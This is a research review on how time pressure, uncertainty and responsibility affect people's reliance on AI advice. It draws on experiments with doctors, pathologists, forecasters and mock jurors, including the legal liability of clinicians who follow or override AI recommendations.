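Following advice is much quicker when it appears beside the case and people can accept it with a single click. Swaroop and colleagues compared this kind of advice with advice shown only after people had given their own answer. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and the participant had to work out which medicine treated the most symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best medicine for 20% and a wrong one for 20%.

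Participants under time pressure saw one timer counting down the whole session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but nothing else happened. Participants had to treat as many aliens as they could, with a bonus for the best performer in each condition, so the pressure came from workload as much as from any deadline. Swaroop and colleagues define overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

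In their first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timers. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 new people, who each worked for 20 minutes, either entirely with the timers or entirely without them.

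This time the effect was clear.

| Second experiment | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice before own answer | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

With timers, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice before answering, but only marginally among those who answered first. People who saw the advice first over-relied significantly more than those who answered first when the timers were on, but not when they were off.

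The higher overreliance reduced accuracy surprisingly little. People who saw the advice first spent 41 seconds on each alien with the timers on, compared with 76 without them, and their accuracy fell by only 3 points. People without advice sped up by about as much, but their accuracy fell by 15 points. Following the AI on some aliens let people speed up without losing much accuracy. They also did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 70%, so they cannot have followed it on every alien.

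Part of the rise from 41% to 59% may have occurred because hurried people made mistakes of their own that happened to match the AI's, particularly when it recommended a medicine that works but isn't the best one. Such matches would not explain why the rise was smaller among people who answered first.

Specialists show a milder version of the same pattern. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The participants assessed all the images alone, then again two weeks later with a working AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for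 half the images.

The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance between a person's first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the AI's. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI say 40% and ended at 30% scored 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but significant increase.

This index ignores the direction of change, so a pathologist who moved from 20% to 10% when the AI's estimate was 40% would still score 0.25 for reliance, although she had moved away from the advice. Two estimates made a fortnight apart will also differ somewhat regardless of the AI's estimate, and probably more when the pathologist is rushed, so some of the increase may be inconsistency. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, partly addresses these problems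 by estimating how well the AI's figure and the pathologist's own earlier figure each predicted her final one. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight on her own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. That supports a real but modest shift towards the advice, although a hurried first estimate is also a less reliable record of what she thinks, which would lower its weight.

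The countdown did not increase the number of correct judgments that became wrong with AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which a pathologist's estimate was at first on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one common test, but moved to the wrong side with the AI's advice. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, 19 with the countdown and 19 without. These 38 estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes such errors more severe, but estimates within each group varied so widely that chance could easily have produced the difference.

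*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, describes an experiment with the same task and the same number of experts, so it is probably not independent evidence. Pathologists gave the AI's advice more weight when it resembled their own mistaken first estimate. Time pressure raised reliance on the AI overall but weakened this tendency. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen it, since people short of time often fall back on what they already believe.

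### Why the studies disagree

The three kinds of time pressure explain some of the disagreement. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied two of them separately. Participants answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation, with a limit on either the time to study the case or the time to reconsider after the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, less time to study the case did not consistently change reliance on the AI, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it. The effects also depended on the type of task.

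| Experiment | What was in short supply | When advice appeared | Reliance under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Time to see the faces | After own answer | More changed answers, mostly because first answers were worse |
| Cao, Gomez and Huang | Time to study the case | After own answer | No consistent change |
| Cao, Gomez and Huang | Time to reconsider | After own answer | Usually lower |
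| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | Time to answer | On request | No increase |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Time for the whole workload | After own answer | Marginally higher |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Time for the whole workload | Before own answer | Clearly higher |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Time to see and answer | With the image | Slightly higher |

Response deadlines produced both the falls and one of the rises in the table, so the kind of pressure cannot fully explain the pattern. The order of events explains more of it. People in a hurry seem to keep whichever answer they have first. If the advice is already on the screen, that answer is often the AI's, and they have no time to revise it. This fits the pathologists, who saw the AI's figure together with the image, two weeks after making their own estimates. People who have already formed a view keep it,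 which fits Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where a tempting answer comes to mind before anyone can type a question into a chat window.

Anchoring is one of several ways time pressure could change reliance on advice, because moving away from a first figure takes time. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and those with less time stayed closer to its prediction. They also cite a study of consumers' price judgments in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring. People can also anchor on their own first answer. In an experiment by Ask and Granhag, criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed and less on new information.

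Another mechanism is that time pressure weakens people's own evidence, which is probably the main reason for the result with faces. Someone who saw two faces for only two seconds makes more mistakes, and so has more to gain from the system's advice. This mechanism works only when time pressure makes the task harder and people still have time to consider the advice. Hua and colleagues' experiment met both conditions.

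Hurried people may also look at less of the evidence when they have an aid. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment with medical X-rays in which participants with a highly reliable aid searched the images less under greater time pressure. This mechanism should worry a hospital most, because a person who stops searching will miss whatever the aid misses. It is also automation bias in the strict sense. Most of the experiments in the table could not have detected it, because they recorded people's answers but not where they looked.

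Finally, people may follow advice to save effort, which works only when following it takes less effort than deciding for themselves. Accepting a recommendation shown beside the alien's symptoms takes one click, but opening a chat window, typing out a puzzle and reading a reply may take longer than guessing. The wish to finish quickly could therefore make people defer more to a recommendation that appears automatically and less to an assistant they have to ask, so the screen's layout could matter as much as the length of the deadline.

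These explanations came after the results, and each rests on a handful of experiments that differ in many other ways. Swaroop and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether it matters if advice comes before or after the person's own answer, because they assigned the order at random. None of these studies combined a presentation limit, a response deadline and a heavy workload in one design while giving some participants advice before their own answer and others advice after it.

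Older studies also disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) for greater dependence on automation under time limits and Rieger and Manzey (2022) for less. Hua and colleagues describe a luggage-screening study in which time pressure lowered accuracy when people worked alone but not when an aid advised them. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people followed the aid more under time pressure, because it could also have held steady if they followed the aid as often as before and it caught the extra errors they made.

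Workload is the most important kind of time pressure in practice, but these experiments test it least. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are under pressure from the number of cases waiting, which a 10-second countdown may not reproduce. A countdown sets the same limit for every case, whereas someone with many cases waiting can hurry through the easy ones to make time for the hard ones. That freedom could make people defer more selectively, if they can recognise which cases are hard, but it could also harm performance. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a limit on the whole session harmed performance more than a limit on each trial.

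The closest these studies come to a heavy workload is the 20 minutes that Swaroop's participants spent treating aliens. The carry-over in the first experiment may matter more for real work than the effect of the timers themselves. People who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after it was removed, even where this made them less accurate. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that they had learned a fast way of doing the task and kept to it. If something similar happens over months of busy shifts, a doctor might still accept recommendations quickly on a quiet night, whether or not she has come to believe that her effort is pointless.

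## How uncertainty changes reliance on advice

Even with plenty of time, a doctor may be unsure whether to admit a patient. Researchers use the word "uncertainty" for several different problems she might have, and some of them make people defer less. At least four appear in experiments on advice:

- Task difficulty. The heart trace is faint, but it has a correct reading that an expert or a good program could find.
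- Self-doubt. The trace is clear, but she misread two others last week and no longer trusts her own reading.
- Unpredictability. She has to say how many patients will arrive tomorrow night, which nobody can forecast well.
- Doubt about the system. The software missed a heart attack on Tuesday, and she wonders what else it misses.

She would probably rely more on the software when the trace is faint or after she makes mistakes, and less after the software makes one. The effect of unpredictability is harder to guess, but in experiments it makes people less willing to use algorithms.

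An older proposal about automation, from Lee and Moray (1994), accounts for much of this. They proposed that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task. Suppose the doctor's confidence in her own reading is 60 out of 100 and her trust in the software is 70, so she follows the software. If her misreadings lower her confidence to 40, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. If the software's error lowers her trust to 50, she goes back to her own reading. A faint trace may lower both numbers, and on this view it makes her more inclined to follow the software only if her confidence falls further than her trust.

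### Hard tasks

Bogert and colleagues showed each participant five easy and five hard photographs of crowds, with between 15 and 5,000 people in them. Each easy photograph was one quarter of a hard one, enlarged to the same size. On the hard photographs, participants were less accurate, took longer and rated their confidence about 0.6 points lower on a four-point scale.

In the first experiment, with 530 people, difficulty raised the weight people gave to advice by about 0.13 when it was labeled as coming from a crowd and by about 0.17 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The difference of 0.036 is small, but it was almost the same in two further experiments. In the second experiment, 514 people received advice under both labels, and the label made a significant difference only on the hard pictures. People therefore relied more on advice from either source when the task was hard,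 and the increase was only slightly larger for the algorithm.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was the true number and half was double that. On easy pictures, people gave good advice more weight than bad, by about 0.11 if it came from the crowd and 0.15 if it came from the algorithm. On hard pictures, this advantage shrank by 0.146, which by simple addition removes it. People seem to have given bad advice about as much weight as good advice on these pictures, probably because someone who cannot estimate the size of a crowd cannot tell that the advice is double the true number. Bogert and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it matters more for the doctor than the effect of the label, because she takes more advice on hard cases and is worse at judging it.

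The hard pictures also lowered people's confidence, so this design does not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of self-doubt. When Bogert and colleagues added all their control variables, including initial confidence, the effect of difficulty on the weight people gave to crowd advice fell from 0.13 to 0.08. One would expect this drop if hard tasks increase reliance partly by making people doubt themselves.

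### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the system

Lee and Moray's idea gives trust and self-confidence equal importance. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, tracked both through good and bad experiences with an AI. They found that only self-confidence guided whether people accepted its suggestions, and that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures. According to a summary by Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, bad advice lowered people's confidence in both the algorithm and themselves. If only self-confidence guides the decision, this creates a vicious circle in which a person follows bad advice, does badly, loses confidence and follows the same poor adviser again.

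This cycle resembles the claim that deferring leads to more deferring, but it depends on a different belief. The person comes to think that she is bad at the task, though she may still believe that a more capable person's effort would change the outcome. In learned helplessness, by contrast, people come to see outcomes as beyond their control.

In Gill and colleagues' own experiment, doubt about the system had the opposite effect. Participants played rock–paper–scissors in sets of 50 rounds. In the rounds with advice, they made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then stayed or switched. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, since people rarely choose at random. Participants often relied on it too little, especially if it had made errors early on, and relied on it more if it had started well. Those who rejected its advice in one round tended to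 reject it in the next.

These players may have avoided this cycle because after each round they saw the result of their choice and what the other choice would have brought, so they could tell whether they or the advice had been wrong. A doctor who admits a patient on the software's recommendation seldom learns what would have happened if she had sent him home.

Gill and colleagues review other studies that fit the idea that it matters whom people blame. Prahl and Van Swol found that after one round of poor advice, people reduced the weight they gave an algorithm's advice much more than the weight they gave a human expert's. Lin, Kim and Tong observed that diabetes patients relied more on an algorithm's advice after their own mistakes, but not after the algorithm's.

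Comparing trust with self-confidence also assumes that the two are separate, and recent work casts doubt on this. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence that the AI expressed. This changed how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened the effect. A confident system may therefore make a doctor more confident in her own judgment without improving it.

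*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarizes six studies in which people rated companies' credit over several sessions with an AI's suggestions. Their first estimates became more like the AI's, and their accuracy improved. This helps the lender, but a researcher who treats the first estimate as the person's independent opinion would underestimate the AI's influence.

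People with low confidence can still make good decisions about advice. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cats, clocks and trucks. For three quarters of the photographs, participants saw an AI's answer beside the picture from the start, with darker shading where the AI was more confident. The AI was less accurate than people for some participants, about as accurate for others and more accurate for the rest. Participants learned the right answer after every picture.

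People did better with help from any of the three AIs, including the one that was less accurate than they were. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts a picture as correct if either the person or the AI would have got it right alone. The AI tended to fail on the same pictures that people found hard. When participants had low confidence, they did not simply adopt its answer, and they did far better than they would have by copying it.

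Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that their participants showed no automation bias. They define this bias as always choosing the AI's answer, which is an extreme standard, but the participants' near-maximum accuracy is strong evidence by itself. They suggest three reasons for the result: people are experts at recognizing everyday objects and know when they are unsure, rating their confidence made them think about each decision, and feedback taught them when to believe the AI. The experiment cannot separate these reasons because every participant had all three advantages. A doctor who reads an unfamiliar kind of scan and learns the result weeks later lacks the first and third, and has the second only if the software asks her to rate her confidence.

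### Outcomes that nobody can predict well

Uncertainty can reduce deference to algorithms. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that the less predictable the outcome, the less willing people were to use even the best possible algorithm.

One explanation is that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. The same small increase in error feels larger when a forecast would otherwise be perfect than when it is already bad. People therefore like a method that is sometimes almost exactly right, even if it is sometimes badly wrong. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this attracts them to human forecasters, whose performance varies more.

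This can reverse a choice. Suppose a hospital must forecast how many patients will need a bed each night, and can use either an algorithm or an experienced nurse. Suppose also that people's displeasure at a forecasting error grows with the square root of the error's size, so that missing by 25 patients feels five times as bad as missing by one.

| | Size of the miss | Average miss | Average displeasure |
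|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet season, algorithm | 1 every night | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet season, nurse | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Flu season, algorithm | 9 every night | 9 | 3 |
| Flu season, nurse | 0 or 25, equally often | 12.5 | 2.5 |

The algorithm has the smaller average error in both seasons. People would choose it in the quiet season, but in the flu season they would choose the nurse, because she is exactly right on half the nights and the algorithm never is. The square root is used here for convenience, and other curves that flatten as the error grows can produce the same reversal.

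Whether this preference is a mistake depends on how much harm errors of different sizes do. If every missing bed does the same harm, choosing the nurse in the flu season adds 3.5 patients to the average miss. If the hospital can use only a nearly exact forecast, a miss of 9 is as useless as a miss of 25, and choosing her is sensible. Another of Dietvorst's studies suggests that people often apply the wrong standard. Chicago Booth describes participants who believed that an algorithm would beat their own forecasts but kept to human forecasting when they learned that it usually missed their performance goal. They judged the algorithm against that goal when they should have compared it with the human forecasts it would replace.

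One habit could explain both this finding and the seemingly opposite results with crowds, where people gave an algorithm more weight as the task became harder. Dietvorst and Bharti found that people choose between methods by how likely each seems to produce a nearly perfect answer. This would favour the algorithm for a hard count, because a photograph of 5,000 people contains a fixed number of them, and a hard photograph removes a person's chance of a nearly perfect answer while leaving a good program's chance largely intact. Tomorrow's admissions are not fixed yet, so a good program will often miss too. People may then favour an experienced nurse, who may seem to have a better chance of hitting the exact number.

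Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice carrying one of two labels, while Dietvorst and Bharti studied which forecasting method people chose. Someone could refuse to let an algorithm make a forecast and still adjust their own estimate after seeing the algorithm's.

The distinction between difficulty and unpredictability may also explain an older disagreement between studies. In an experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, cited by Bogert and colleagues, people relied less on algorithms as tasks became more difficult. Logg and colleagues found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms. The participants in the Abeliuk experiment were forecasters, and a forecast can be difficult because the outcome is unpredictable. A proper test of this explanation would vary difficulty and unpredictability separately with the same participants.

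### Following advice against one's own judgment

People sometimes follow an AI's advice about an outcome that nobody can predict. *Trust and reliance on AI* (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024) studied this with a game played for money. In the design described in *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grützner, 2023), an investor either keeps her money or hands all of it to a partner. The experimenters triple the amount handed over, and the partner then keeps everything or returns half. An investment of €10 therefore brings back €15 or nothing, so investing is profitable on average only if the partner returns half more than two times in three. The investor has a new partner every round. In one round, she receives advice based on the new partner's past decisions, labelled as coming from an expert or an AI.

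Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing advice came from an AI made people over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often cost them money and also affected other people in the game.

Overreliance is hard to define here because nobody can know beforehand what the partner will do. Schreck and colleagues test for it with counterintuitive advice, which they compare with what the investor says she would expect and with the choices of a control group that plays without advice. The investor has no experience showing that the advice is better than her own judgment. Someone with a high opinion of AI could still argue for following it because a computer may interpret a partner's record better than she can. That argument is weak when the record clearly contradicts the advice, since the adviser has no other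 information.

These results do not conflict with Dietvorst and Bharti's. The partner either returns the money or doesn't, so a prediction is either right or wrong. Diminishing sensitivity to error matters only when errors differ in size. Here they don't, so the appeal of an occasional near-perfect forecast cannot lead people to avoid the algorithm.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how often people give up their own judgment when the stakes seem high. Participants first saw reminders that mistakes could kill children, then played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. They gave an answer and a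 confidence rating, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
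| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| First confidence of those who kept their answer | 66 out of 100 | 67 out of 100 |
| First confidence of those who changed it | 49 out of 100 | 50 out of 100 |

In the laboratory, the robot was wrong in roughly 72% of disagreements because it disagreed at random and there were only two possible answers. Participants would have done much better by ignoring it. They reversed their decision to fire or hold back in more than 60% of disagreements. Those who had been less confident changed their minds more often, as expected from Lee and Moray's idea. Laboratory participants who changed their minds were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have given way without being convinced.

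The online experiment compared trust and self-confidence more directly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9, and the larger the gap in the robot's favour, the more often they changed their answers. The ratings don't prove what caused the changes, because people who have just deferred to a robot may rate it highly to justify doing so. But they suggest that people deferred because they thought the robot was better at the task, and not merely to be agreeable.

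People should be suspicious of a robot that disagrees with them half the time on a question with two possible answers, because two parties who were both good at the task would usually agree. But someone who feels that she is guessing can explain the disagreements just as well by her own poor memory, and without feedback she cannot find out which explanation is right. The people who sorted distorted photographs so well learned the correct answer every time. The tasks differed in too many other ways to show that feedback caused the different results, but both results fit the idea that self-doubt is most harmful when people get no feedback.

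People may resist a robot's advice more when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often wrote that a computer could not understand right and wrong. None mentioned following the advice blindly. Their comments are weaker evidence than their behavior would be, but doubt about the system may well depend on the question. A soldier could, for example, trust a machine to recognize a target and still reject its advice on whether to attack.

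Advice had a weaker effect in Pearson and colleagues' experiment with real and synthetic faces. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 17.3 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues take this as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, following it more often when it was useful.

A comparison with unaided people suggests instead that the guidance moved people towards right and wrong answers about equally often. An earlier group judged faces without guidance and got 67% right. People with that accuracy would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct pieces of guidance and 13 of the 40 incorrect ones without seeing any of them. The guidance therefore added about four agreements with correct guidance and four with incorrect guidance, which would explain why the guided group's accuracy, at 66%, was almost the same as the unaided group's.

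The supposed source made no significant difference either. On average, people agreed with 48.4 of 80 pieces of guidance when they thought it came from an AI and 46.9 when they thought it came from humans. Their reports of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces. The faces were difficult but not impossible to judge, which may be why the advice had less influence than in the drone simulation. The experiment did not vary difficulty, so it cannot confirm this.

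### Uncertainty and time pressure together

The doctor on the night shift is both rushed and unsure, and the two conditions might strengthen each other, but none of these experiments varied a deadline and a kind of uncertainty independently. Hua and colleagues showed faces for only two seconds, which also made the task harder, so the effects of haste and difficulty cannot be separated.

*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, added a timer to a simplified version of Klingbeil and colleagues' game. The analysis covered 71 people, nearly all aged 18 to 24, although the plan called for at least 104. Each made 16 decisions with advice but no timer, then 16 with both. Half the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT and half from another participant. Neither the timer nor the source significantly affected how often people followed the advice, and the timer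 did not change the effect of the source.

Participants always made the timed decisions after the untimed ones, so practice could have hidden the effect of time pressure. Every decision also involved the same uncertainty about what a stranger would do, so the thesis tests whether time pressure matters under uncertainty, but not whether it matters more than it would in a clear situation.

A fuller test would give doctors faint and clear heart traces, with and without a deadline, and show some of them the recommendation from the start. If hurried people keep their first answer, the deadline should raise deference most when the trace is faint and the recommendation is shown from the start, because unsure doctors won't have formed their own answer first.

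## How responsibility shifts when an algorithm advises

Suppose a doctor leans towards admitting a man with chest pain, but she is unsure of the heart trace and the software recommends sending him home. She follows the recommendation, and he has a heart attack that night. According to the common account, deferring to the software shifted responsibility for this outcome away from her. But "responsibility" can mean at least four things, and the claim may be true of only some of them.

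- Causation. Her decision helped to cause the harm, because he would have been in a hospital bed if she had kept to her first view. The recommendation helped to cause it too, but that doesn't make her decision any less of a cause.
- Felt authorship. She may feel that she made the decision, or that she only signed off on the software's. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency.
- Blame. She deserves blame if she should have known better. If the software reads heart traces more accurately than she does, and nothing about this patient suggested an exception, she may deserve none.
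- Legal liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, explain that a malpractice claim in the United States or Germany generally requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused. She is not liable if a competent doctor could have made the same decision.

She helped cause the harm, however she feels about it. She might lie awake for weeks over a decision no court would fault. If she had accepted the recommendation without opening his record, and he had turned out to have only indigestion, she would deserve some blame for carelessness, but he would have no injury to sue over.

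### The argument that people defer to share the blame

The idea that people defer in order to shed responsibility rests on four premises:

1. Deciding alone is unpleasant when one is unsure.
2. Advice offers someone or something to share the blame.
3. People foresee this when they decide.
4. The prospect changes what they choose.

The first premise is plausible but has little direct evidence. The closest is an experiment on shared decisions, which also tests the second and fourth premises. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had 399 people, most of them students, play a game in which one person chose either to take €12 and leave a recipient €2, or to give them both €10. Some people chose alone. Others chose with a second person, or with a computer that picked each option as often as people had in an earlier session. In these pairs, the unequal split went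 ahead only if both partners chose it.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone. Those who shared it with the computer felt about as little responsible as those with a human partner. This supports the second premise, at least for how responsible people feel. (Summaries of the study differ. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in a conference abstract, reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, while the abstract of the published version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), reports none. In the 2018 data, human and computer partners differed on only one measure: people felt about 19 points more responsible for the earnings of a fellow player when the computer made that player's choice.)

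Sharing the decision did not clearly reduce guilt about the unequal split, so it may not make deciding less unpleasant. It also did not significantly change what people chose, which counts against the fourth premise. In an earlier experiment by Dana and colleagues, which Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 65% of people chose the selfish option when two had to agree on it, compared with 26% when they decided alone, but that comparison had only 20 participants.

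People with a partner also had a legitimate reason to feel less responsible. The partner could block the unequal split, so they had less control over the outcome. The software in the emergency department cannot block the doctor's decisions, so its advice might do less to relieve her sense of responsibility. The game also involved no doubt about the facts, and players only had to decide whether to be generous.

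*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that onlookers see even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, although they strongly regard the assistants as tools. Active assistants received more credit than blame, so they are of limited use for deflecting blame.

Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which people could delegate a decision affecting someone else to a human or to an algorithm that reproduced human behaviour. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human, whatever the outcome. If people foresaw this reaction, they might avoid handing decisions to machines.

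*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people use a machine as cover for dishonesty. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned more money for higher reported numbers. About 95% of those who made the reports themselves were honest. When a machine made the reports, about 75% were honest if they wrote explicit rules for it, 50% if they chose examples for it to learn from, and 15% if they turned a dial between accuracy and profit. The vaguer methods let people obtain a dishonest report without explicitly telling the machine to lie.

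In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half did so whatever the method. People apparently used the cover when they had it but did not seek it out, which fits poorly with the third premise. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. The cover may therefore come more from vague instructions than from the machine. A doctor who approves a recommendation has less cover, because the screen states exactly what she is approving.

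### Whether people still feel like the author

Researchers can ask people whether they felt in control, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Intentional binding, an indirect measure, avoids this problem. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they tend to judge the two events as closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras reported in 2002 that this happened when people pressed the key deliberately, but not when a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch.

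In one version of the test, people watch a clock hand and report where it was when they pressed the key and when they heard the tone. In another, they estimate the time between the two. Suppose the true interval is 500 milliseconds, and a person estimates 480 when she only watches the events and 400 when she presses the key herself. The 80-millisecond difference is the binding, and researchers treat a larger difference as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

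Berberian and colleagues used this measure in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings, and binding weakened as the autopilot did more of the work. This is usually taken to mean that they felt less in control of what the aircraft did. That feeling may have been accurate, since they were doing less.

Other researchers dispute the usual interpretation. Buehner (2012) found binding even when a machine pressed the key, as long as the press caused the result. Suzuki and colleagues (2019) found about as much binding when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves. If these researchers are right, binding reflects the belief that one event caused another, regardless of who acted. The weaker binding under heavy automation might then mean only that people saw a looser connection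 between the key and the aircraft's movement.

Intentional binding also works only over very short intervals. A doctor's decision to send a patient home has its effect hours or days later, so researchers studying such decisions have to rely on what people say. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, for example, participants read one of three versions of a fictional legal decision that turned out badly, and the analysis links perceived responsibility to ratings of ownership and control.

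This is weak evidence that AI changes how responsible people feel. The three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the human had and how easily the human could intervene, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. The questions about control also closely resembled the scenario descriptions. Someone who reads that a person had little chance to override the AI, and then rates that person's control as low, may only be repeating what the scenario said.

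The money game also suggests that people can feel less like the author of a decision without feeling less guilty about it. In an experiment described earlier, Chong and colleagues found that people often blamed themselves for an AI's failures. A person may feel she hardly made a decision and still blame herself for letting it stand.

### Whether people punish overriding more than following

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied how a jury might judge a doctor advised by AI. They asked about 2,000 American adults to consider a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor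 could have made that decision, and higher ratings implied less liability.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study with new samples in the United States and Germany. They included German doctors because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. The table arranges the results of both studies by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged the doctor | Usual dose, as AI advised | Usual dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
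|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues' text gives the German doctors' rating of 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a scale that ends at 7.)

In the 2020 sample, agreeing with the AI added 1.22 points to the doctor's rating whichever dose she gave, and giving the usual dose added 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. By 2023, the two effects among Americans had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. A doctor who rejects advice to give the usual dose loses both benefits, while one who rejects advice to give an unusual dose loses the benefit of agreeing with the AI but keeps that of following standard practice, and the two roughly cancel out. When the dose was unusual, German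 lay people gave the doctor almost no extra credit for agreeing with the AI, but German doctors gave her a good deal of credit for it.

People therefore judge overriding an algorithm's advice more harshly than following it, at least when the advice matches standard care. Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was wrong when doctors accepted it and right when they rejected it. Participants may have been reacting to the missed chance to avoid the harm as much as to the disagreement with a machine.

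Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 lay people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed. When no AI was mentioned, 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did so when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

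Following a wrong all-clear gave the radiologist little protection compared with having no AI, since a gap of six percentage points could easily be chance in groups of this size. Overriding a correct warning raised the share who sided against her by almost 20 points. Part of that increase may be reasonable, because the AI's finding showed that the bleed was visible on the scan and the radiologist had been warned about it. Repeating the study with a warning from a human colleague would show how much of the penalty comes from disagreeing with an AI.

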